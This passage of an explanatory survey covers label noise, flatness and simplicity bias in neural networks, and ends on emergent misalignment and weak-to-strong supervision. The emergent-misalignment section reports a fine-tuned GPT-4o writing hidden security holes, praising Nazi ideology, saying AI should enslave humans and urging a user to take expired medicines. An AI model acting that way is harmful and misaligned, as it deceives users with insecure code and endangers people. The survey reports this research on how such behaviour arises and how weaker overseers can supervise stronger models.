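To see why, consider the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and its trace is their sum. At zero loss, H is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the training examples. The random steps have covariance (η²σ²/B)H for a batch of B examples, so they are larger in directions of high curvature. The loss also pulls the weights back more strongly in those directions. If the curvature is h, each step multiplies the displacement by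 1 − ηh before adding new noise, and its variance V settles where

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²h/B,

which gives V = ησ²/(B(2 − ηh)), or about ησ²/(2B) for small steps. The curvature has cancelled, and the weights fluctuate by the same amount in every curved direction.

A displacement with variance V raises the average loss by ½hV. Added over all directions, this is

(ησ²/4B) × trace(H).

The fluctuating weights therefore have a lower average loss where the trace is smaller. Nothing pulls the weights back along the set of zero-loss solutions, so a small push toward lower trace accumulates. This push has the same effect as adding the last expression to the loss as a penalty. Larger steps, noisier labels and smaller batches strengthen it. Momentum also strengthens it, multiplying the penalty by ten at the common setting of 0.9.

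Damian and colleagues credit Blanc and colleagues with the first analysis of this effect, which covered only small movements around one solution. Damian and colleagues proved that label-noise SGD gets close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, even when it starts at zero training error. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) described the whole path for very small learning rates η in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. The drift per step is proportional to η², so the weights take about 1/η² steps to drift a fixed distance.

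### A model with two weights

For a model with output f = uv and a single training label of 1, every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss, and the trace there is u² + v². The trace is about 16.06 at (4, 0.25), while its lowest value on the curve is 2, at (1, 1).

In this model, the drift can be calculated exactly. Let r be the difference between the output and the noisy label. One step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru, and multiplying out gives

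new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

When η is small, the difference between u² and v² shrinks at every step where r isn't zero. At (4, 0.25), r = 0, so ordinary SGD stays there. With η = 0.01 and label noise of ±0.5, the difference falls from 15.9 to 0.1 in about 200,000 steps, and the weights then fluctuate near (1, 1). Halving η would make the decrease take about four times as long.

Damian and colleagues tested the effect in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two sets of weights that fitted every training label but did badly on test images. The first came from gradient descent on the full training set and had a test accuracy of 76 per cent. The second came from a network that had memorised random labels before learning the true ones, and its test accuracy was 48 per cent. SGD with labels flipped at random with probability 0.2 moved to flatter solutions from both starting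 points. It matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights when it started from the first set, and came within one percentage point when it started from the second. Test accuracy was strongly correlated with the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, but the correlation doesn't establish that flatness caused the improvement.

### From flatness to sparsity

Moving (u, v) from (4, 0.25) to (1, 1) makes the loss flatter around the solution but keeps the product uv at 1, so no prediction changes. With several features, moving to a flatter solution can also change the function the model computes.

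Li and colleagues studied linear regression with each weight written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². The trace is then proportional to Σ mⱼ(uⱼ² + vⱼ²), where mⱼ is the average squared value of feature j in the training data. For a given wⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. The flattest solution therefore minimises

Σ mⱼ|wⱼ|.

This is a weighted version of the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it tends to make many weights exactly zero, so the solution is sparse.

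In the first section's example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, ordinary gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ from zero reaches (1, 2), where the weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 9. The sum is 10 at (0, 2.5) and only 5 at (5, 0), so fresh label noise instead favours (5, 0), which uses only the first feature. We can't tell from a single example whether that is the right feature.

If the true weights are sparse, label-noise SGD can find them with enough examples. Li and colleagues proved this for random inputs and labels that are correct apart from the fresh noise. When only κ of the d true weights are nonzero, label-noise SGD with sufficiently small steps recovers the true weights as closely as desired from about κ ln d examples. If ten of 10,000 features matter, κ ln d is about 92, though the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. Ordinary gradient descent from very large starting weights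 needs on the order of d examples. With n examples, its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error of always predicting zero, so at least 90 per cent of that error when n is 1,000 and d is 10,000.

Gradient descent from small starting weights can also find sparse solutions in this model, but it trains more slowly. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, showed that label noise removes the need for tiny starting weights. They analysed a continuous-time version of training with non-negative weights and proved that it solves a weighted Lasso problem (least squares with an ℓ₁ penalty). This training recovers the correct features under conditions on how the features overlap. Their analysis, too, assumes that a sparse rule can fit the underlying labels exactly.

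### Whether flat solutions are simple or accurate

A sharp solution can compute the same function as a flat one. In the two-weight model, (100, 0.01) has a trace of about 10,000 but gives the same output as (1, 1). *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues, 2023) cites Dinh and colleagues, who used this kind of rescaling to show that networks that generalise well can be arbitrarily sharp. The trace alone is therefore a poor guide to clean accuracy.

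The flattest solution may still be a good one. Gatmiry and colleagues proved this for deep linear networks that learn a matrix from measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. Alexander and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare optimisers. If the measurements are sufficiently varied, the flattest solution nearly minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. Recovering a 100-by-100 matrix of rank one then takes on the order of 200 measurements, up to logarithmic factors, compared with on the order of 10,000 when choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries.

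That theorem assumes that all the measurements are correct. It describes the flattest solution but does not show that training reaches it. The kind of simplicity also depends on the architecture. Gatmiry and colleagues found a preference for low rank at every depth above one, but they report that in networks with only diagonal weight matrices, the preference for sparsity disappears as depth goes to infinity. They consider the general link between flatness and generalisation largely unexplained.

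### Training on labels that are always random

In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to a network's weights when fresh noise replaces every label, leaving nothing to learn. They proved that when the network's answer disagrees with a label, a small enough training step reduces the norm of every layer. This holds for networks, such as those with ReLU neurons, in which scaling down one layer brings the output closer to zero. When the output has the wrong sign, moving it toward zero reduces the loss, so the gradient step shrinks the layer.

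With two classes and purely random labels, half the labels differ from the network's predictions, whatever it predicts. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that the weights of a single neuron shrink almost to zero in this case. In experiments with one hidden layer, all the weights shrank if the neurons had no bias terms. With bias terms, the weights did not vanish, but the biases became so negative that the neurons stopped responding to almost any input.

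Zhang and colleagues' networks could memorise random labels because those labels stayed fixed. A network can't memorise a label that changes every time.

Moderate label noise can reduce test error when it is redrawn at every training step. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden neurons on an artificial classification task with 60 inputs. Without noise, the network fitted the training data but had a test error of 49 per cent. When they gave each label a 20 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one at every step, the test error fell to 21 per cent. The average number of neurons active for a given input also fell, from about 94 to 47. The cause of the improvement isn't certain, because training took longer with noise and fewer active neurons don't necessarily mean a simpler function.

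### What changes when the wrong labels are fixed

The main limitation of this theory is its assumption that the noise is redrawn at every step, whereas a dataset's wrong labels usually stay the same. When redrawn noise averages zero, the average target is still the correct label. A fixed error changes the target itself, and once the network has fitted that error, its weights are no longer pushed in random directions.

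In the two-weight model, suppose the label is permanently recorded as 1.5 instead of 1. Training from (4, 0.25) with very small steps keeps u² − v² almost constant and ends near (4.01, 0.37). The output there is 1.5, the solution is still sharp, and further training changes nothing. If noise of the same size were instead redrawn at each step, the output would stay near 1 and the weights would move toward (1, 1).

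Ordinary SGD has some noise of its own, because each step uses only part of the data. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed that this noise also favours sparse solutions in regression with squared weights. In their continuous-time model, SGD reaches the solution that noiseless gradient descent would reach from smaller starting weights. The reduction for feature j is a factor of

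exp(−2ηmⱼ ∫L dt),

where the integral adds up the training loss over time. Slow training therefore produces a stronger preference for sparsity, but the effect ends when the loss reaches zero. The theorem also covers wrong labels if the model can fit them all. However, fitting n labels with random errors generally takes about n nonzero weights, so the sparse true rule is no longer among the solutions that SGD can end at.

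Fixed errors do behave like fresh noise when the network can't distinguish the mislabelled examples from others like them. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on two copies of the same input, one labelled 0.5 and the other 1.5. No weights fit both. SGD that picks one copy at random at each step performs the same updates as label-noise SGD with a label of 1 and noise of ±0.5. If the two inputs differ enough for a larger network to memorise both labels, this source of noise disappears once it has done so. The theory of fresh noise is therefore more relevant to a network that is still averaging over conflicting labels than to one that has fitted them all.

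Adding fresh noise while training on a dataset that already contains fixed errors would still penalize curvature. At small noise levels, however, the penalty would select among solutions that fit the wrong labels, and the sparsest or flattest of these isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Sparse solutions and fixed label noise

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, analysed this problem for linear regression with fixed noise. They considered the solution that minimises a chosen norm among those that fit every label, because different optimisers tend to minimise different norms. Gradient descent from zero minimises the ℓ₂ norm, while in some settings Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, finds the solution whose largest absolute weight is smallest.

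Interpolation can provably be benign for the ℓₚ norm, (Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), whenever p is above 1 and the data have enough weak directions. The sufficient conditions in the proof become much stricter as p approaches 1. With 1,000 examples, these conditions require far more than 1,000 weak directions for p = 2 and far more than 30 million for p = 1.25.

Benign overfitting can fail for the ℓ₁ norm. Barzilai and Shamir gave a case in which each feature takes one of two opposite values at random. The excess error is then at least of order σ² log n, which grows with the number of examples n, with a probability that doesn't shrink as n increases. Earlier positive results for the ℓ₁ norm depend on their assumption that the inputs are normally distributed. The ℓ₁ solution was also clearly worse than the ℓ₂ one in a small demonstration with 75 noisy points on a curve and 2,000 features.

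Together, the two lines of work suggest that a preference for a small ℓ₁ norm can help or hurt, although Barzilai and Shamir did not study label-noise SGD. The preference recovers a sparse rule efficiently when the labels to be fitted are correct. If the model must also fit fixed errors, the same preference may make those errors affect predictions on new inputs, whereas the ℓ₂ solution could have limited this harm by spreading the errors' effect across many small weights.

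### When noisy data make simple models competitive

A learner that doesn't have to fit every label can benefit from simplicity even with fixed errors. Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, studied models chosen by their classification error plus an explicit penalty λ × R(f), where R(f) might be the number of leaves in a decision tree. With two classes and a flip rate ρ below one half, the expected error on noisy labels is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times the clean error, the formula from the first section. Dividing the noisy objective by 1 − 2ρ shows that it has the same minimum as

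clean error + (λ/(1 − 2ρ)) × R(f).

Label noise therefore acts like a stronger penalty on complexity. If a decision tree is trained on clean data with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf is worth adding when it cuts the error by more than one percentage point. With 20 per cent label noise, the leaf must cut the error on clean labels by more than 1.67 points, and with 40 per cent noise by more than five.

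Noise also narrows the gap in error between good and slightly worse models. Suppose a complicated model has a clean error of 5 per cent and a simple one 10 per cent. At 40 per cent noise, their expected errors on noisy labels are 41 and 42 per cent. Someone who accepts any model within two percentage points of the best would reject the simple model on clean data but accept it on noisy data.

Boner and colleagues proved that, when noise shifts the best model far enough, every model that newly enters the near-optimal set is simpler than the best model on clean data. For decision trees without a penalty, they showed that more features become nearly as useful as the best one, which suggests but doesn't prove that the near-optimal set grows. The simpler model can also be less accurate, because the stronger penalty may remove real detail along with the errors.

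These results concern decision trees, rule lists and similar models fitted with an explicit penalty on complexity. Training a network until it fits every label involves no such trade-off between error and complexity.

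## When the errors follow a rule of their own

The explanations so far rely on wrong labels having little in common. But when errors follow a rule, a network can learn the false rule in the same way as the true one. If the false rule is also simpler, a bias toward simple functions may make the network more likely to learn it instead of the true one.

### The same problem with two answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a preprint by Konstantin Krestnikov, compares the two kinds of error directly. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one, so the two were equally common.

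Correctly simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x gives 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 15. In the first corpus, the errors were random, so the wrong derivation might end in 2x + 11 and the next problem would have an unrelated mistake. In the second corpus, the errors were consistent (the preprint calls them coherent), and each type of problem had one false rule. One rule was a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here and a predictable wrong answer to every similar problem.

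Researchers usually measure a model's preference by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a single wrong answer. This measure is misleading when errors can take many forms.

Suppose an error can take 12 forms, about the average in the random corpus. A model that matches the training frequencies, but can't predict which error goes with which problem, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. It divides the other 0.5 among the 12 wrong answers, so each gets about 0.042. The correct answer is 12 times as probable as each wrong one and wins every pairwise comparison. With a single false rule, the correct answer and the wrong answer each get 0.5, so the comparison is a tie. Judging by pairwise accuracy, the model would therefore seem to filter out random errors and accept consistent ones, even though it gives correct and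 wrong answers equal total probability in both corpora.

Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 12 × 0.042) = 0.5. Frequency matching gives 50 per cent however many forms the errors take, so a share above 50 per cent is evidence of a real preference for correct answers.

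### Random errors and consistent errors

The table below gives results for four model sizes, averaged over four training runs. All figures are percentages, and the baseline for each share is 50. The last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong answers have the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: share against the one wrong answer in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible wrong answers | Consistent errors: share | Consistent errors: share at equal length |
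|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

The largest model preferred correct answers to random errors, but its share of 59.0 per cent was only 9 points above the baseline, while pairwise accuracy was 37 points above 50 per cent. A second corpus with a different generator gave nearly the same share, 59.4 per cent.

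The smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the first corpus, but the measure can understate their preference. It sums the probability a model puts on many wrong answers, and the smaller models put some on wrong answers that never occurred in training. Krestnikov estimated this bias by training models on a related corpus with no wrong answers, where the share of probability on correct answers should be 100 per cent. It was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. The measure could therefore miss a weak preference in a small model. On the second corpus, which has fewer possible wrong answers per problem, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upward.

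No model preferred the correct answer when the errors were consistent. The share of pairs in which models preferred the correct answer was slightly below 50 per cent, mainly because the false rules gave shorter answers, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. This result also depends on correct and false derivations being equally frequent. In a separate test, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the derivations followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent did. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure in this test because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

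The result for consistent errors also held outside mathematics. Krestnikov replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

The preference for correct answers over random errors did not shrink when the errors were more common. With four random errors for each correct derivation, matching the training frequencies would give a 20 per cent share of correct answers, but the 86-million-parameter model reached 36.1 per cent, and 31.4 per cent on problems with answers of equal length.

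When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions to test problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8 per cent right, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with consistent errors. Part of that gap may arise because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers, as random labels do in image classification.

### A consistent rule that did lose

One exception was a consistent rule that added a fixed constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the derivation correct. Against this rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Each problem had only one possible wrong answer, almost the same length as the correct one, so neither of the measurement problems explains the result.

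Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One possibility is that this rule adds a step to ordinary multiplication, whereas a(b + c) = ab + c leaves a step out of ordinary expansion. A model can prefer the true rule to a consistent false one, but it isn't clear which properties of the false rule determine whether it does.

### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the preprint made a stronger argument based on description length. The more bits a false system takes to state, the harder it should be for a model to accommodate, and so the more strongly the model should prefer correct answers. Two experiments seemed to support this, but both relied on comparisons with a single wrong answer.

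In the first experiment, each type of problem had several false rules, and the generator picked one at random for each problem. With two rules, a learner needs one extra bit per problem to record which one the generator picked.

| False rules per type | Pairwise accuracy | Share against all possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
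| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy by 32 points but left the share almost unchanged. The model had only divided the probability among the wrong answers, without moving it to the correct ones.

The second experiment used a single false rule with an increasing number of constants. The rule multiplied a by b and then added one of L constants, chosen by the remainder when |a| is divided by L. At 86 million parameters, increasing L from 1 to 64 raised the correct answer's share from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent when it was compared only with the one wrong answer in the corpus. When it was compared with all the answers the rule could have produced, the share fell slightly, from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. A model that hasn't learned which constant applies spreads its probability over many of them, so each wrong answer gets only a small part of it.

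Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference depends on the false system's description length. The current version of the paper also drops the claim that models prefer consistent false rules to true ones because the false rules are simpler as text, and the claim that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size.

### Errors that the model can predict

Another experiment kept the same set of possible wrong answers and changed only the method of choosing among them. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem selected one of ten constants, which the generator added to the correct product. A model can learn this pattern and predict the error on a new problem. Other corpora used the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, or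 a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned.

In this experiment, Krestnikov tested models with at least 418 million parameters on new problems. The table gives the results at 474 million parameters.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share against all possible wrong answers | Correct answer's share against the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | not available |
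| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

When the model could predict the error, the correct answer's share fell from about 5 points above the baseline to about 7 points below it. The same difference appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. This suggests that the share depends on whether the model can predict the wrong answer, rather than on how many constants the false rule contains.

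But a share of 43.4 per cent doesn't show that the model favoured the false rule. On problems with answers of equal length, the correct answer had 64.2 per cent of the probability given to it and the chosen wrong answer together. If these averages described a single problem, the correct answer would have about 43 per cent of the total probability, the chosen wrong answer about 24 per cent, and all other wrong answers together about 32 per cent. A model that had fully learned both rules and matched their frequencies would give the correct answer and the chosen wrong one 50 per cent each.

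The low share could mean the model moved probability to the false system, or that its predictions of the correct computation were less certain. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities and deleted the trained models, so the existing results cannot separate these explanations. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

The experiment is also limited because the larger models processed less than half of their training texts, and all the selector tests used one family of arithmetic problems. Architecture may matter too. With random errors, a 413-million-parameter model of an older design had a share of 51.2 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for a newer design of nearly the same size. The results are therefore weak evidence about much larger commercial models.

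### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one to learn

In these experiments, a false answer competed directly with a true one. A preference for simple patterns can also do harm when every training label is correct, if two patterns fit the labels but only one holds on new data.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) shows how strong this preference can be. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, then scrambled some of the features across the test examples. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to about chance. Scrambling all the others made no difference, so the networks had relied only on the simplest feature. If that feature stops predicting the label, a network trained this way has learned no other feature it can use.

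Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, formally defined features and established simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can hurt performance on some groups in the data just because the groups differ in how complex they are for the model, even when all groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut.

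### Noisy inputs and the three-bit AND

Errors in the inputs can make the wrong function fit the training data best. Peters and colleagues studied this by labelling random strings of bits correctly and then flipping each input bit with probability p. The network trains on the noisy strings but has to give correct answers on clean ones. A label no longer matches its string whenever the flips have changed the string's correct answer. These mismatches follow a pattern because they depend on the function and the string.

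The three-bit AND function shows how this can go wrong. It is 1 for the input 111 and 0 for the other seven. If the network sees 111 after the noise, the original was also 111 with probability (1 − p)³. The label is therefore more likely to be 0 than 1 when

(1 − p)³ < 1/2, which means p > 1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.206.

At a flip rate of 0.25, only about 42.2 per cent of training examples with the noisy input 111 have the label 1. For every other noisy input, the label 0 is even more common. The best predictor on the noisy data is therefore the constant 0, which is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, while AND is wrong 14.5 per cent of the time. On clean inputs, AND is always right and the constant is wrong on one input in eight.

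The constant function is also simpler than AND, with a sensitivity of 0 rather than 0.75. But it already has the lower loss, so a bias toward simplicity isn't needed to explain why a network would learn it.

Some functions don't have this problem. Three-bit majority outputs the more common bit. If each input bit is flipped with probability 0.25, a noisy input such as 110 still has the label 1 about 66 per cent of the time. The correct function is the best predictor on noisy inputs for parity and for majority over an odd number of bits, at any flip rate below one half.

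Peters and colleagues found that transformers could learn majority and parity functions from noisy inputs. They trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, an older type of sequence model, at each noise level to compute the majority of three or five relevant bits among 20 to 50. Even at modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM. Parity over four of 20 bits was harder, and many transformers failed to learn it, but transformers still succeeded more often than LSTMs.

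Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random functions, each depending on a few of ten input bits, and the transformers usually failed. They came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, with little overfitting, but did badly on clean inputs whenever the best predictor for noisy data differed much from the target function. For every function sampled, that predictor was no more sensitive than the target.

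They also derived how far sensitivity falls on average for random functions of many bits. The target has an average sensitivity of n/2 for n bits. The best predictor on noisy inputs has an average of approximately

(n/π) arccos(2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)).

For 20 bits and a flip rate of 0.2, the best predictor's sensitivity is about 6.9 on average, compared with 10 for the target. But Peters and colleagues give a function for which noise makes the best predictor more sensitive.

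### Escaping a planted simple solution

Simplicity bias may not have caused the failures on random functions, because the simpler predictor usually also had a lower loss. To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues looked for a target that was about as accurate on noisy inputs as a simpler alternative.

The target function depends on eight of 14 input bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are 1. At a flip rate of 0.2, the best predictor on noisy inputs also outputs 1 when exactly two of them are 1. Both functions are right about 62 per cent of the time on noisy inputs, with the best predictor ahead by about 0.4 percentage points. The best predictor is also simpler, with a sensitivity of about 2.6 instead of 3.5, but it gives the wrong answer on 28 of the 256 possible clean settings of the eight bits.

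The transformers moved toward the simpler function. The LSTMs also failed, but for a different reason, as they memorised the training data.

The researchers then added a term of about −λI to the transformers' loss, where I is the sensitivity of the learned function and λ sets the term's strength. This lowers the loss of more sensitive functions, so it works against the simplicity bias. (Their abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, which is the opposite of this formula.) With λ near 1, transformers could learn the target.

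The method worked only for a narrow range of λ. It also failed for majority over four bits at a flip rate of 0.32, where the simpler function was much more accurate on the noisy data. Changing the bias can therefore help when two functions have nearly the same loss, but it may not be enough when the wrong one has a clearly lower loss.

High noise is important to all these failures. At flip rates below about 0.10, the target was usually still the best predictor for the random functions tested. The experiments also used uniformly random strings with independent flips, and natural text has neither property.

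### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Language models sometimes learn a broader rule than their training data require. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole.

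The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology, claims that AI should enslave humans, and advice to a bored user to try expired medicines. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

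The insecure code is a kind of consistent error. Two rules fit it, "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "behave harmfully in general", and the training data contain no other requests to distinguish them. The general rule may be simpler because it doesn't need a condition for when it applies. The seven-example table in the first section has the same structure.

The control experiments support the idea that the model learned something more general than a coding habit. Training on secure code did not cause similar misbehaviour. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. In that context, the code no longer suggested that the assistant was malicious.

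However, the fine-tuned model still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions, so it hadn't simply adopted a rule to be harmful everywhere. Models also misbehaved more often when Betley and colleagues asked them to answer in a form that resembled the training data, such as a Python string. The models seem to have learned something between the narrow rule and the general one.

Betley and colleagues found the effect in a language model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on that training. Early stopping doesn't look like a simple remedy, because in one family of models misalignment began to rise after about 40 training steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving.

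### Is the general solution easier to learn?

If gradient descent is biased toward the general solution, that solution should be easier to reach than one that confines the harmful behaviour to a single subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. This would fit the pattern in simpler models, where gradient descent favours small weights and noise favours flat solutions.

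Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and also behaved better on unrelated questions. A large gap would suggest that training could reach a narrower solution that fitted the financial data just as well.

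On 24 questions, the largest gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. It shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harm, so the first figure was probably mostly due to chance. Runs with a lower training loss tended to be more misaligned. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but it is weak evidence, because changing the learning rate does not particularly favor a narrow solution. The test also covered only one model and one dataset, and it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

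The spread of harmful behaviour may not require a preference for simple rules. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that activations on training prompts and on unrelated prompts shifted in similar directions. In one of the two layers they examined, the shifts were more alike when an unrelated prompt's activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. This relationship was much weaker in the final layer. When a network represents two prompts similarly, training on one tends to change its answers to both, just as an image classifier pools labels across similar pictures.

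Forgetting may also contribute to misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular ones caused some too. The popular answers presumably contained little harm for the model to generalise from, so fine-tuning may have weakened some of its earlier safety training.

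How stable the misaligned state appears depends on details of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose in the first phase and dropped after only 40 safe examples. It did not return in the third phase, as if a little safe training had made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

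But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues gave both sets similar lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further training on risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden changes in the direction of the trained weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Emergent misalignment still appeared, but answer length affected how easily the model seemed to move in and out of it, so a comparison of narrow and general solutions would also need to control for length.

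## Learning from weaker teachers, wrong solutions and a model's own labels

A weaker model tends to make similar mistakes on similar inputs, so its errors are not purely random, but they rarely follow a single rule as simple as a(b + c) = ab + c. Whether a student model copies these mistakes also depends on what it learned before training on them, and a language model may have learned more about the task in pretraining than its teacher did.

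### A small model teaching a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for the people. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels alone. To find the larger model's ceiling, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

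PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy on the correct labels. In one of their experiments, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6 per cent of ImageNet test images taught a model with a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. The student reached 64.2 per cent, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42 per cent.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification datasets, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the performance gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size.

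Students did worst at reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap. This is discouraging for the original question, since developers use reward models to train assistants from human feedback.

The students also copied many of their teachers' mistakes. With two classes, suppose the teacher is wrong on a share e of the examples, and the student departs from the teacher on a share a of the teacher's wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. The student's gain in accuracy is then

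ea − (1 − e)b.

If the teacher mislabels 30 per cent of examples (e = 0.3), and the student corrects 40 per cent of those errors (a = 0.4) but gets wrong 5 per cent of the examples the teacher labelled correctly (b = 0.05), the gain in accuracy is 0.12 − 0.035 = 0.085. The student scores 78.5 per cent against the teacher's 70, although it repeats 60 per cent of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that student and teacher often agreed on noticeably more examples than the teacher labelled correctly, which can happen only if the student copies some errors.

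Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's mistakes from limited data. In preliminary tests with artificial teachers, students performed better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

The student copied the teacher more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often peaked before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the true peak raised the PGR by 15 points over the end of training, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Choosing the stopping point with the teacher's labels raised it by only about 5 points, because the validation labels contained the same errors.

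A change to the loss worked better. Burns and colleagues trained the student on a mixture of the teacher's prediction and its own prediction rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) × teacher + α × rounded student.

If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.2, the student rounds its own prediction to 1 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.8, which moves the student toward its own answer. For the smallest teacher and largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It relies on the student usually being right when it confidently disagrees with the teacher, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse.

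These results may overstate how well weak supervision works. The students' pretraining text contained human-level answers to many such tasks, so they already had knowledge that weak supervision could bring out. Pretraining had also probably done little to teach them what errors a small model makes, whereas a future model might be very good at predicting human errors. The image experiment avoids the first problem because its students had learned from unlabeled images.

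### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

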